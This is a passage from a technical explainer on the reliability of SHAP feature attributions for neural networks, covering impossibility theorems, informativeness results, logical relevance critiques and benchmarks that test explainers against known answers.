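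3. **Calculate the distance for each pair of runs.** Fifty inputs give 500 distances, and a reasonable noise floor is the value that 95% of them do not exceed. Pairs from the same input share runs, so they carry less information than 500 independent distances would. If the final comparison will use averages of five runs, divide a Euclidean noise floor by $\sqrt{5}$. Compute it separately for each network that the comparison will include.

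4. **Choose the measure that fits the claim.** Euclidean distance suits claims about how much credit features receive, and top-$k$ distance suits claims about a short list. Claims about the most important feature need a direct count of how often it changes. Correlations over a whole ranking are a poor choice when many features have values near zero. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), such features made the rankings of 47 features noisy for tree ensembles, with average correlations of only 0.76 to 0.79 between seeds.

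5. **Test near-ties on the difference between the two features.** Suppose the first feature's SHAP value minus the second's is 0.002, −0.004, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.003 in five runs. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.0029. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% interval for the mean of $T$ samples as $\pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, but for only five runs the multiplier should be 2.78. The interval then runs from about −0.003 to 0.005. It includes zero, so the analyst should report a tie.

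6. **Avoid rerunning until the order looks significant.** Repeated checks make a false result more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide sequential tests that allow for this, and they also correct for having picked the leading features from the same data. The tests assume independent, normally distributed estimates. Kernel SHAP's estimates are somewhat correlated, but in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments the tests remained valid and slightly conservative.

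7. **Enlarge the background if the noise floor exceeds the smallest difference that matters.** When the program evaluates all coalitions, averaging five runs of 100 rows gives the same result as one run with those 500 rows, so the first runs are not wasted. Confirming a true gap of 0.001 in step 5 would take about 35 runs, or 3,500 rows. If the output is a probability, that gap is a tenth of a percentage point, and reporting a tie is usually the better choice.

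## Inferring a network's behaviour from its SHAP values

People commonly take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither conclusion follows in general, even from exact values for a stated network, input, value function and background. As an example of the second conclusion, they cite researchers who studied eligibility criteria for cancer trials and concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

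### One SHAP value and three different slopes

A network with a single input is enough to show the problem. It has only two coalitions, the empty one and the full one, so the SHAP value is the output minus the average output:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose the background data are uniform between −1 and 1, and the input is 0.1. If $f(x) = x$, the output is 0.1 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 0.1. Raising the input raises the output, as one might infer from the positive SHAP value.

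Another function equals $0.2 - x$ between −0.1 and 0.3, and −0.025 everywhere else. Its output at 0.1 is also 0.1. It averages 0.1 over the middle interval, which has length 0.4 and so contributes 0.04 to the integral. The remaining length of 1.6 contributes 1.6 × (−0.025) = −0.04. The average is therefore 0 and the SHAP value is again 0.1, but raising the input slightly from 0.1 lowers the output. If the function is instead flat at 0.1 on the middle interval, the SHAP value is still 0.1, but small changes to the input don't affect the output.

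| Output between −0.1 and 0.3 | Output elsewhere | SHAP value at 0.1 | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 0.1 | Output rises |
| $0.2 - x$ | −0.025 | 0.1 | Output falls |
| 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.1 | No change |
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0 | Output rises |

The last function matches the first everywhere near the input, yet its SHAP value is zero. Some of these functions jump at −0.1 and 0.3. A ReLU network cannot jump, but it can use steep ramps instead, with a small adjustment to the outer level to keep the same average.

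### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features, for every explainer that is complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

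The two properties reduce the general problem to the one-input case. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, linearity lets us consider each $f_j$ separately, and completeness fixes its attribution at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. Any function in the table could be one term of a larger network.

The theorem also needs two conditions on the setting. At least one training row in the background must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the analyst is asking about. The class of networks must also be varied enough to include ones that behave in a chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some network has that behaviour and that number as its attribution.

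To state what this means for a user, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability $h$ of answering "falls". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the networks whose output rises, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all those whose output falls. The theorem states that

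$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so no test based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof compares a rising network and a falling network that have the same attribution. The rule uses only the attribution, so it returns the same $h$ for both. It is right about the rising network with probability $1 - h$ and about the falling one with probability $h$, and these add up to 1. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all such networks, so their sum is at most 1.

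The gradient at the input would separate the functions in the table, since its values are 1, −1, 0 and 1. It gives the right direction for a small enough change, but how small depends on the network. The theorem covers marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

### Worst cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem can depend on networks that nobody would train. If training tends to produce functions that rise steadily, like the first one in the table, SHAP values might still be a good guide to how those functions behave.

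Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies. The first is a calculation for the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at 1. For suitable backgrounds, the SHAP value has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these functions. With $n = 2$ and the uniform background used above, the proportion is about 24%. For example, $x^2 - x$ has a slope of +1 at 1, but its output there is 0 and its average over that background is 1/3, so its SHAP value is −1/3. The calculation shows that errors can occur even with simple functions, but it gives little evidence of how often they occur in trained networks.

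They also reply with an experiment, in which they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone, and three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's outputs at 20 points.

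These outputs determined the correct answers to two practical questions. In algorithmic recourse, someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. The correct answer was whichever change gave the higher output on average. In spurious feature detection, someone wants to know whether the network responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The correct answer was "yes" if the output varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases.

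Bilodeau and colleagues then tried to answer both questions from attributions alone. They tested for recourse by checking whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, and for spurious features by checking whether its absolute value did, trying 40 thresholds for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local explainers did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). But these also failed in many other cases, and no explainer did much better than guessing on images.

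The image results are weak evidence against SHAP in particular. The researchers tested ten randomly chosen pixels at a time, and one pixel rarely has much effect on an image network. For speed, they also estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels.

The recourse results have a less obvious problem, which is that the threshold test ignores whether a feature is above or below its average. In a linear network, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so a positive SHAP value means a negative coefficient when the feature is below its average. The test would therefore do little better than guessing even for a linear network, where dividing the SHAP value by that difference recovers the coefficient exactly. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did better when its reference was each feature's minimum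 instead of its mean, because no feature can be below its minimum.

The recourse experiment is thus good evidence against reading a positive SHAP value as advice to raise the feature, as some published work does. It is weaker evidence that the values contain no information about the slope. The theorem avoids this weakness because it allows a different rule for every input and background.

The results for spurious features on tabular data are harder to dismiss. In a linear network, larger coefficients tend to produce larger SHAP values, so the test had a fair chance of working. Bilodeau and colleagues got similar results when they moved features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range, so the failure isn't limited to very small changes. Some of the failure may be due to estimation noise, because they used 100 background rows and 500 sampled coalitions.

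### What SHAP values do establish

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as a way to divide among the features the difference between a function's output and its average. By that definition, 0.1 is correct for the first three functions in the table, because each one's output exceeds its average by 0.1. The theorem refutes only the interpretation of SHAP values as predictions of the effect of changing a feature, but that interpretation is common among people who use them.

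If a feature has a non-zero exact marginal SHAP value, the network's output depends on that feature for at least some combinations of input and background values, because a feature that the network ignores always gets zero. But a feature that the network uses can also get zero, as the last function in the table shows.

If two networks have different exact SHAP values for the same input and settings, they compute different functions, but they may still agree near that input. The first and last functions in the table agree between −0.1 and 0.3, and their SHAP values at 0.1 differ only because the functions differ elsewhere. Such a gap between a teacher and its student therefore doesn't show that the two respond differently to this input or similar ones. Equal values prove even less, since the first three functions in the table have the same SHAP value but respond in three different ways.

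For an additive network, an analyst can learn more from SHAP by explaining several inputs. A single SHAP value gives the height of the feature's curve at one point, relative to the curve's average, but not its slope. Subtracting one value from another cancels the average. For the falling function, the SHAP value falls from 0.1 at an input of 0.1 to 0 at an input of 0.2, and this change of −0.1 equals the change in the output.

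Inferring a network's behaviour from its SHAP values stops working when features interact. In the toy network that multiplies two inputs, flipping one of them changes its SHAP value by 1 but the output by 2.

### Querying the network directly

An analyst who wants to know how the output responds to a change in an input can make the change and run the network again. Comparing the outputs at 0.1 and 0.2 is enough to tell the rising function from the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach once the analyst has stated the question precisely, and they calculate how many runs it takes.

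Suppose the analyst wants to know whether moving a feature within a range $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input. The analyst tries $n$ random values of the feature and looks for a change in the output. If the feature has no effect, this test never reports one, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is

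$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a smallest important change of 0.01, the fraction is 0.4. Five runs then give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one random trial reveals the effect drops to about 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, which is still a tenth of the runs in the earlier Kernel SHAP example with 20 features.

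The guarantee depends on knowing $L$, and for a deep network the analyst may only know a very loose upper bound. If $L$ is 100 instead of 1, testing a single feature takes about 575 runs instead of five. Moving a feature on its own can also create an input that would never occur, an objection that critics also raise against marginal SHAP. Queries also test only what the analyst thinks to test. An analyst who doesn't know which of 500 features to examine might reasonably use SHAP to choose candidates and then query the network about them, as long as they remember that a SHAP value of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

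### How much an explanation rules out

The theorem concerns particular questions about behaviour near one input. Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything of substance about the model.

They start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the output for the input $x_0$ reduces this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give that output. Learning the explanation reduces it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have that explanation. It isn't enough for the second set to be smaller, because the functions that remain might still be able to behave in every way that was possible before. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

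$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{s_1\,g(z_1) + \dots + s_n\,g(z_n)}{n}\right]$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are random inputs, and each label $s_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supremum picks out the function that fits the labels best. A set that contains only one function has a complexity of zero, because a fixed function fits random labels no better than chance. An explanation is informative if

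$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Suppose we know that a function of one input between 0 and 1 has one constant value on the left half and another on the right, and the background is uniform. If an input on the left has an output of 0.5 and a SHAP value of 0.4, the average output must be 0.1, so the value on the right is −0.3. The output and SHAP value at one input therefore determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of any known grid, although with more cells it no longer identifies the function completely.

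If the function can have any number of steps instead of only two, the SHAP value still fixes its average at 0.1. But the function can match any labels at a finite number of sampled points by using extremely narrow steps there, with other steps elsewhere to bring the average back to 0.1. The functions consistent with the SHAP value can therefore fit random labels as well as the functions allowed before it was known, which means the SHAP value is not informative.

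The proof for decision trees with several features follows the same idea. The marginal SHAP values for $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, randomly sampled points share none. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each sampled point in its own tiny leaf, give it any output, and still have the required SHAP values. This works for every tree and every input. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. If fitting the sample uses all of them, none are left to correct the average output, so the SHAP values rule out some of the possible fits. SHAP is therefore informative for depth-limited trees if the sample is large enough.

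Additive models are often cited as a clear success for SHAP because it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative about additive models built from trees of unlimited depth. The two claims are compatible because SHAP gives a feature's contribution only at the input being explained. If that contribution can change arbitrarily fast, its value at one input does not restrict its values elsewhere.

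Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even on a known grid. In another of their examples, two features are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal line. Marginal SHAP also uses the model's outputs away from that line. If a function averages zero on the data, changing its outputs off the line can produce the required SHAP values while leaving every prediction on the line the same. The SHAP values then give no new information about the model's behaviour on real inputs.

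Günther and colleagues conclude that common post-hoc explanations give no tangible information about complex black boxes such as deep networks. Their SHAP proofs are about trees, grids and additive models, so extending the conclusion to neural networks is plausible but goes beyond what they prove. In their result, a tree is "shallow" if its depth has any limit known in advance, so SHAP is formally informative even about trees of depth 1,000. A network with a fixed architecture is limited in a similar way. Under their definition, an explanation is informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, so the definition can't distinguish an explanation that reveals a great deal from one that reveals almost nothing.

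Gradients fail the same test, because if all we know about a function is that it is differentiable, its slope at one point places no useful restriction on it anywhere else. This is consistent with the better results for gradients in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, which tested only changes close to the input.

One remedy is to know more about the model, for example that its output changes slowly. Another is for the provider to guarantee that the explanation stays nearly constant across a stated neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues prove that such a guarantee makes gradients informative for functions whose gradients are bounded. For SHAP, the guarantee would not be enough to show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. In the one-input example, the SHAP values of the rising and the falling function both change at a rate of 1 near the input, so both would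 come with the same guarantee. Reporting the SHAP values of several neighbouring inputs would distinguish the two functions.

### A relevant feature with a value of zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé judge SHAP against a logical definition of feature relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

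Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two binary features. In one version, the model has these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output, but fixing $x_2$ at 1 does not. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_1\}$, which makes $x_1$ relevant and $x_2$ irrelevant.

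The four inputs are equally likely and the features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The value function averages the rows that match the present features:

- $v(\varnothing) = (-0.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75$
- $v(\{x_1\}) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1$
- $v(\{x_2\}) = (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25$
- $v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1$

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0$$

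$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero even though $x_1$ guarantees the prediction, and all the credit goes to $x_2$. Changing the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ can make $\phi_2$ arbitrarily large while $\phi_1$ stays at zero. Using a single reference doesn't fix the example either, because with (0, 0) as the reference, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ still gets more, at 1.

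The zero for $x_1$ is the more serious of the two results. $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, so the effects cancel. A reader who takes the zero to mean "no influence" would be wrong by almost any standard, since flipping $x_1$ changes the output from 1 to 1.5.

The 0.25 for $x_2$ is easier to defend. The model does use $x_2$, which determines whether the output is −0.5 or 1.5 when $x_1$ is 0. Only when $x_1$ is 1 does $x_2$ make no difference. The SHAP value also includes the effect of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is absent. This counts as an error if the reader wants to know what guarantees this prediction, but not if they want to know how the output came to differ from the average.

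Some of the examples also depend on which model output SHAP is used to explain. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a classifier with three features and four classes, labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7. It predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 1. The paper treats the labels as numbers, which gives SHAP values of 0, 0.08 and −0.5 for one input in class 1, so the deciding feature again gets 0. But class labels are only names, and people normally explain the score or probability of a class. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the first feature gets 0.5 and the other two get 0, as the logical standard would suggest.

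A feature can have a nonzero SHAP value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a classifier with two binary features outputs 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for everything else. For the input (1, 1), fixing the first feature at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the second feature is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is −1/8. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) prove that classifiers with binary inputs and outputs can show such problems for arbitrarily many features. In some of them, an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value.

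They also construct models with continuous outputs, models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and models that are differentiable any number of times. In each, the relevant feature gets a SHAP value of zero and the irrelevant one does not, so smoothness doesn't prevent this problem. The word "pervasively" in their title refers to this range of model types. They built all the examples to have the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs in networks trained on real data.

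### Corrected scores

According to Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, the fault lies in the value function, and Shapley's formula can stay as it is. They replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from voting theory, where a voter's power depends on how often they turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In the first two-feature example, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ have value 1 and the other coalitions have value 0, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature's exact score is always positive because the feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and removing it makes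 that set insufficient.

The corrected scores show what guarantees a prediction, but they omit some of the information in SHAP values. They are never negative and always add up to 1 for a model that is not constant, so they don't show how far the output is from the average or whether a feature raised or lowered it. They also don't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because in a model with one input, that input always gets a score of 1, whether the output rises or falls.

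These scores are also hard to compute, because the calculation requires checking, for very many coalitions, whether any combination of the other features could change the prediction. This is hard to prove for a large network, so the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks a sample of inputs instead. It treats a coalition as sufficient if no input in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting scores are accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. If the sample contains few matching inputs, a coalition can pass the test only because the sample contains no counterexample. Precise measurements make this likely, just as they distort conditional SHAP values calculated directly from the records.

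Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP library on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using logistic regression, nearest neighbours, trees, boosted trees and convolutional networks. They gave nuSHAP the same samples the SHAP library had drawn. When they compared the five highest-ranked features for each input, they found essentially no correlation between the two rankings. They present this as evidence that SHAP's rankings are flawed, but that conclusion follows only if sufficiency is the right standard. If we accept SHAP's own definition, the result shows that the two scores measure different things and that neither can replace the other.

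## Testing SHAP against a known answer

A test of SHAP needs a correct answer that does not come from SHAP. Sarpong and Commey point out that no such answer exists for a network trained on real data, so researchers create one. They build a network by hand, plant features in artificial data, or change a trained network's inputs or weights and check whether the explanation fits the result. Each test uses its own definition of a correct explanation, and the most common error is to score an explanation of the model against the features that matter in the data rather than those the model uses.

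### A feature that the network needs and the outcome does not

Suppose a network has to predict $z$ from two sensors. One measures $x_1 = z + d$, where $d$ is interference. The other measures only the interference, so $x_2 = d$. $z$ and $d$ are independent and have mean zero. A network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly.

On the input (3, 1) the network outputs 2. Because it is linear, each marginal SHAP value is a coefficient times the feature's distance from its average:

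$$\phi_1 = 1 \times (3 - 0) = 3 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = -1 \times (1 - 0) = -1$$

These values correctly describe the network. If we replace $x_2$ with its average of 0, the output rises from 2 to 3, so the actual reading of 1 lowers the output by 1. But $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$, so someone who scored the explanation by which features are related to the outcome would mark the −1 as a mistake.

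Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction only by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a non-zero attribution although it does not predict the disease.

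*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of the sensor problem. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero value. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem either. If $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected output is 1.5 given only $x_1 = 3$, and 0 given only $x_2 = 1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 1.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, so the suppressor still gets credit, now with the opposite sign.

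Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero attribution should imply a statistical association between the feature and the outcome. They argue that people rely on this whenever they compare an explanation with expert knowledge, look for scientific discoveries, or choose interventions. The objection is sound for those uses, since a doctor who saw a large SHAP value for age could easily conclude that age predicts the disease.

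The reply, based on Chen and colleagues' distinction, is that marginal SHAP is meant to be true to the model. Haufe and colleagues question whether the network in such an example "uses" the suppressor, since the output is independent of the suppressor. Their objection is correct if the interference itself changes, because both readings then move together and their difference stays at $z$, but not if only the second reading changes. If the second sensor breaks and reads 0, the network outputs 3, and an engineer who wants to anticipate this needs the −1.

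One tool for the question about the outcome is the covariance between each feature and the network's output, which in this example is the variance of $z$ for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend this idea to nonlinear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They start from a local explanation, such as Kernel SHAP's, and measure how each feature varies with it in nearby data. In a test where the model multiplied two signals after removing shared interference from each, Kernel SHAP gave the suppressor substantial importance and the new method gave it almost none. The new method is better for someone studying the outcome, but the engineer would miss the broken sensor by using it.

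### Planted features

Many benchmarks repeat this confusion on a larger scale. Researchers generate data in which chosen features determine the outcome, train a network on the data, and check whether the explainer gives those features the most credit. This test is valid only if the network learned the rule that generated the data.

One early benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), defined importance as statistical dependence on the outcome and found that many popular explainers did poorly. OpenXAI, a widely used toolkit from 2022, generates clusters of data with attributions that are provably correct for the most accurate possible model. In *XAI-Units* (2025), Lee, Wong and colleagues object that training rarely produces that model, so the proof may not apply to the network being tested.

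*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests SHAP and other explainers on trained networks with 20 features, but still calculates the correct attributions from the function that generated the data. It evaluates only inputs that the network classified correctly, about 921, 851 and 840 out of 1,000 on its three datasets. This restriction does not ensure that the attributions are correct for the network, because a network can choose the right class for reasons that differ from the generating function.

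Image benchmarks often take the outline of an object as the correct answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects this for photographs, since a network may identify a bird partly by its background, and instead places simple shapes on busy cartoon scenes. This makes it more plausible, but not certain, that the network uses the shape. Lee and colleagues found that about 95% of the attribution from Integrated Gradients fell on the shape when shapes and backgrounds occurred in every combination equally often. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure was 53%, because the network had learned to use the background. A benchmark that rewarded attribution on the shape would have given Integrated Gradients a lower score for reflecting this.

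Even a correct attribution to a planted feature does not show how the network uses that feature. *Feature salience* (2026) describes networks that may subtract out a watermark as a nuisance, and notes that attributions alone cannot distinguish this from using the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know what each one does. Each network has a single behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. The researchers work out the expected attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, and measure how far each explainer's attributions are from the expected ones. The table gives the mean squared error for the hand-built networks.

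| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (SHAP) | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME, linear | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same Shapley values if they use the same baseline, so the large gaps between their benchmark results can't come from SHAP's definition. Kernel SHAP's regression returns the exact values for any network once it includes every coalition. The gaps are therefore more likely to come from sampling too few coalitions than from the linear surrogate, which Lee and colleagues blame because they consider it a poor fit for nonlinear networks. If so, the benchmark measured the effect of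 the number of coalitions sampled, which is a setting of the program.

The errors in the permutation-sampling row may not be mistakes either. Suppose a network multiplies a number by 2 when a category is 0 and by 5 when it is 1. When the number and category are both 1, the output is 5. Setting the number to 0 lowers the output by 5, and setting the category to 0 lowers it by 3. With (0, 0) as the reference, the exact SHAP values are 3.5 for the number and 1.5 for the category. Whenever features interact, then, even a perfect SHAP estimate differs from an expected answer based on removing one feature at a time.

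Hand-built networks are especially good for exposing faulty software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where some inputs cannot affect the predicted class. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that a popular library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, they could not have been sure that the fault was in the explainer. For example, Integrated Gradients' error on the logical AND rose from 0 to 0.044 when a trained network replaced the hand-built one, perhaps only because the trained network had not learned the rule exactly.

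Training can also make a larger network depend on a known input. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured how much of each attribution fell on that word, with 1 as the ideal. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.00, permutation sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. In the less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08. The drop may mean that the explainers failed or that the trigger had less control over the output, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

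### When the network's own response is the answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the correct answer on the trained model by removing a component from the input and recording how much the output changes. For images, they use silhouettes of artificial birds and remove a wing or a beak. The original bird dataset includes training pictures with missing parts, so that a bird without a wing is not an unfamiliar input for the network. Because the standard is the model's own behaviour, the test remains valid even if the model is inaccurate.

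They also turned the silhouettes into time series by tracing the distance from the bird's centre to its outline, and generated a table with three features. Their similarity score is the sum, across all features, of the smaller of the true and estimated shares, so a perfect match scores 1. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
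| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |

The plain gradient scores near-perfectly on the table almost directly because of how the correct answer was defined. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is nearly what a gradient measures. SHAP instead explains the difference from a reference of 0. For the function $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2$ at (0.2, 1), lowering each feature slightly gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. The exact SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.25, which give shares of 0.29 and 0.71, so the exact SHAP explanation would score only 0.62.

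Kernel SHAP's score of 0.007 on the time series has other likely causes. It treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, although the correct answer concerned whole parts of the bird, and it used a small background set of typical examples. A SHAP variant that grouped the points into windows scored 0.424. The classifier in that experiment was also a linear model on randomly generated features rather than a neural network. For the silhouettes, Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples, and its ranking among the methods depended on the measure. On a second measure, based on how well a method ranks relevant pixels above random ones, guessing scores 0.5. Kernel SHAP scored 0.85 and LIME 0.93, while Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient were close to 0.5.

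### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests need no artificial data. In a deletion test, an analyst ranks the features by their attributions, then replaces them with reference values one at a time, starting from the top, until all are replaced. The analyst reruns the network after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output drops early. An insertion test starts from the reference values and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise early. The score is the area under the curve of output against the number of features replaced or restored.

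In the sensor example with a reference of 0, deleting $x_1$ first takes the output from 2 to −1 and then to 0, while deleting $x_2$ first takes it from 2 to 3 and then to 0. SHAP ranks $x_1$ first, which gives the faster drop. The ranking is right in the sense that the top features have the most effect on this network when they are removed in that order and replaced with 0.

The replacement for a deleted feature can make the results misleading. A black rectangle in a photograph is itself a pattern, and the network may react to it instead of the missing content. Redundant features also distort the curve. If either of two features is enough to keep the output at 1, deleting one has no effect, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it was unimportant. The test also favours explainers that work by deletion, including SHAP, as the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrated.

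Some versions measure the network's accuracy instead of its output, so they take the outcome into account. If $z$ and $d$ each have a variance of 1, the sensor network's mean squared error is 0 with both inputs, 1 without $x_2$, and 2 without $x_1$. The test therefore supports an explainer that credits $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a defect because $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome. The result is correct, however, as a test of whether the network needs $x_2$.

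### Retraining without the top features

The "remove and retrain" (ROAR) procedure avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. The analyst computes attributions for the whole dataset, replaces the highest-ranked features in every example with an uninformative value, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. The explainer passes if accuracy falls further than it does after removing random features.

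Removing features and training a new network tests whether the remaining data can make up for what is missing, which depends on the data and the training method. If two features are always equal and the original network uses only one, marginal SHAP credits only that one. After it is removed, a new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, so SHAP fails the test even though it correctly identified the feature the original network used.

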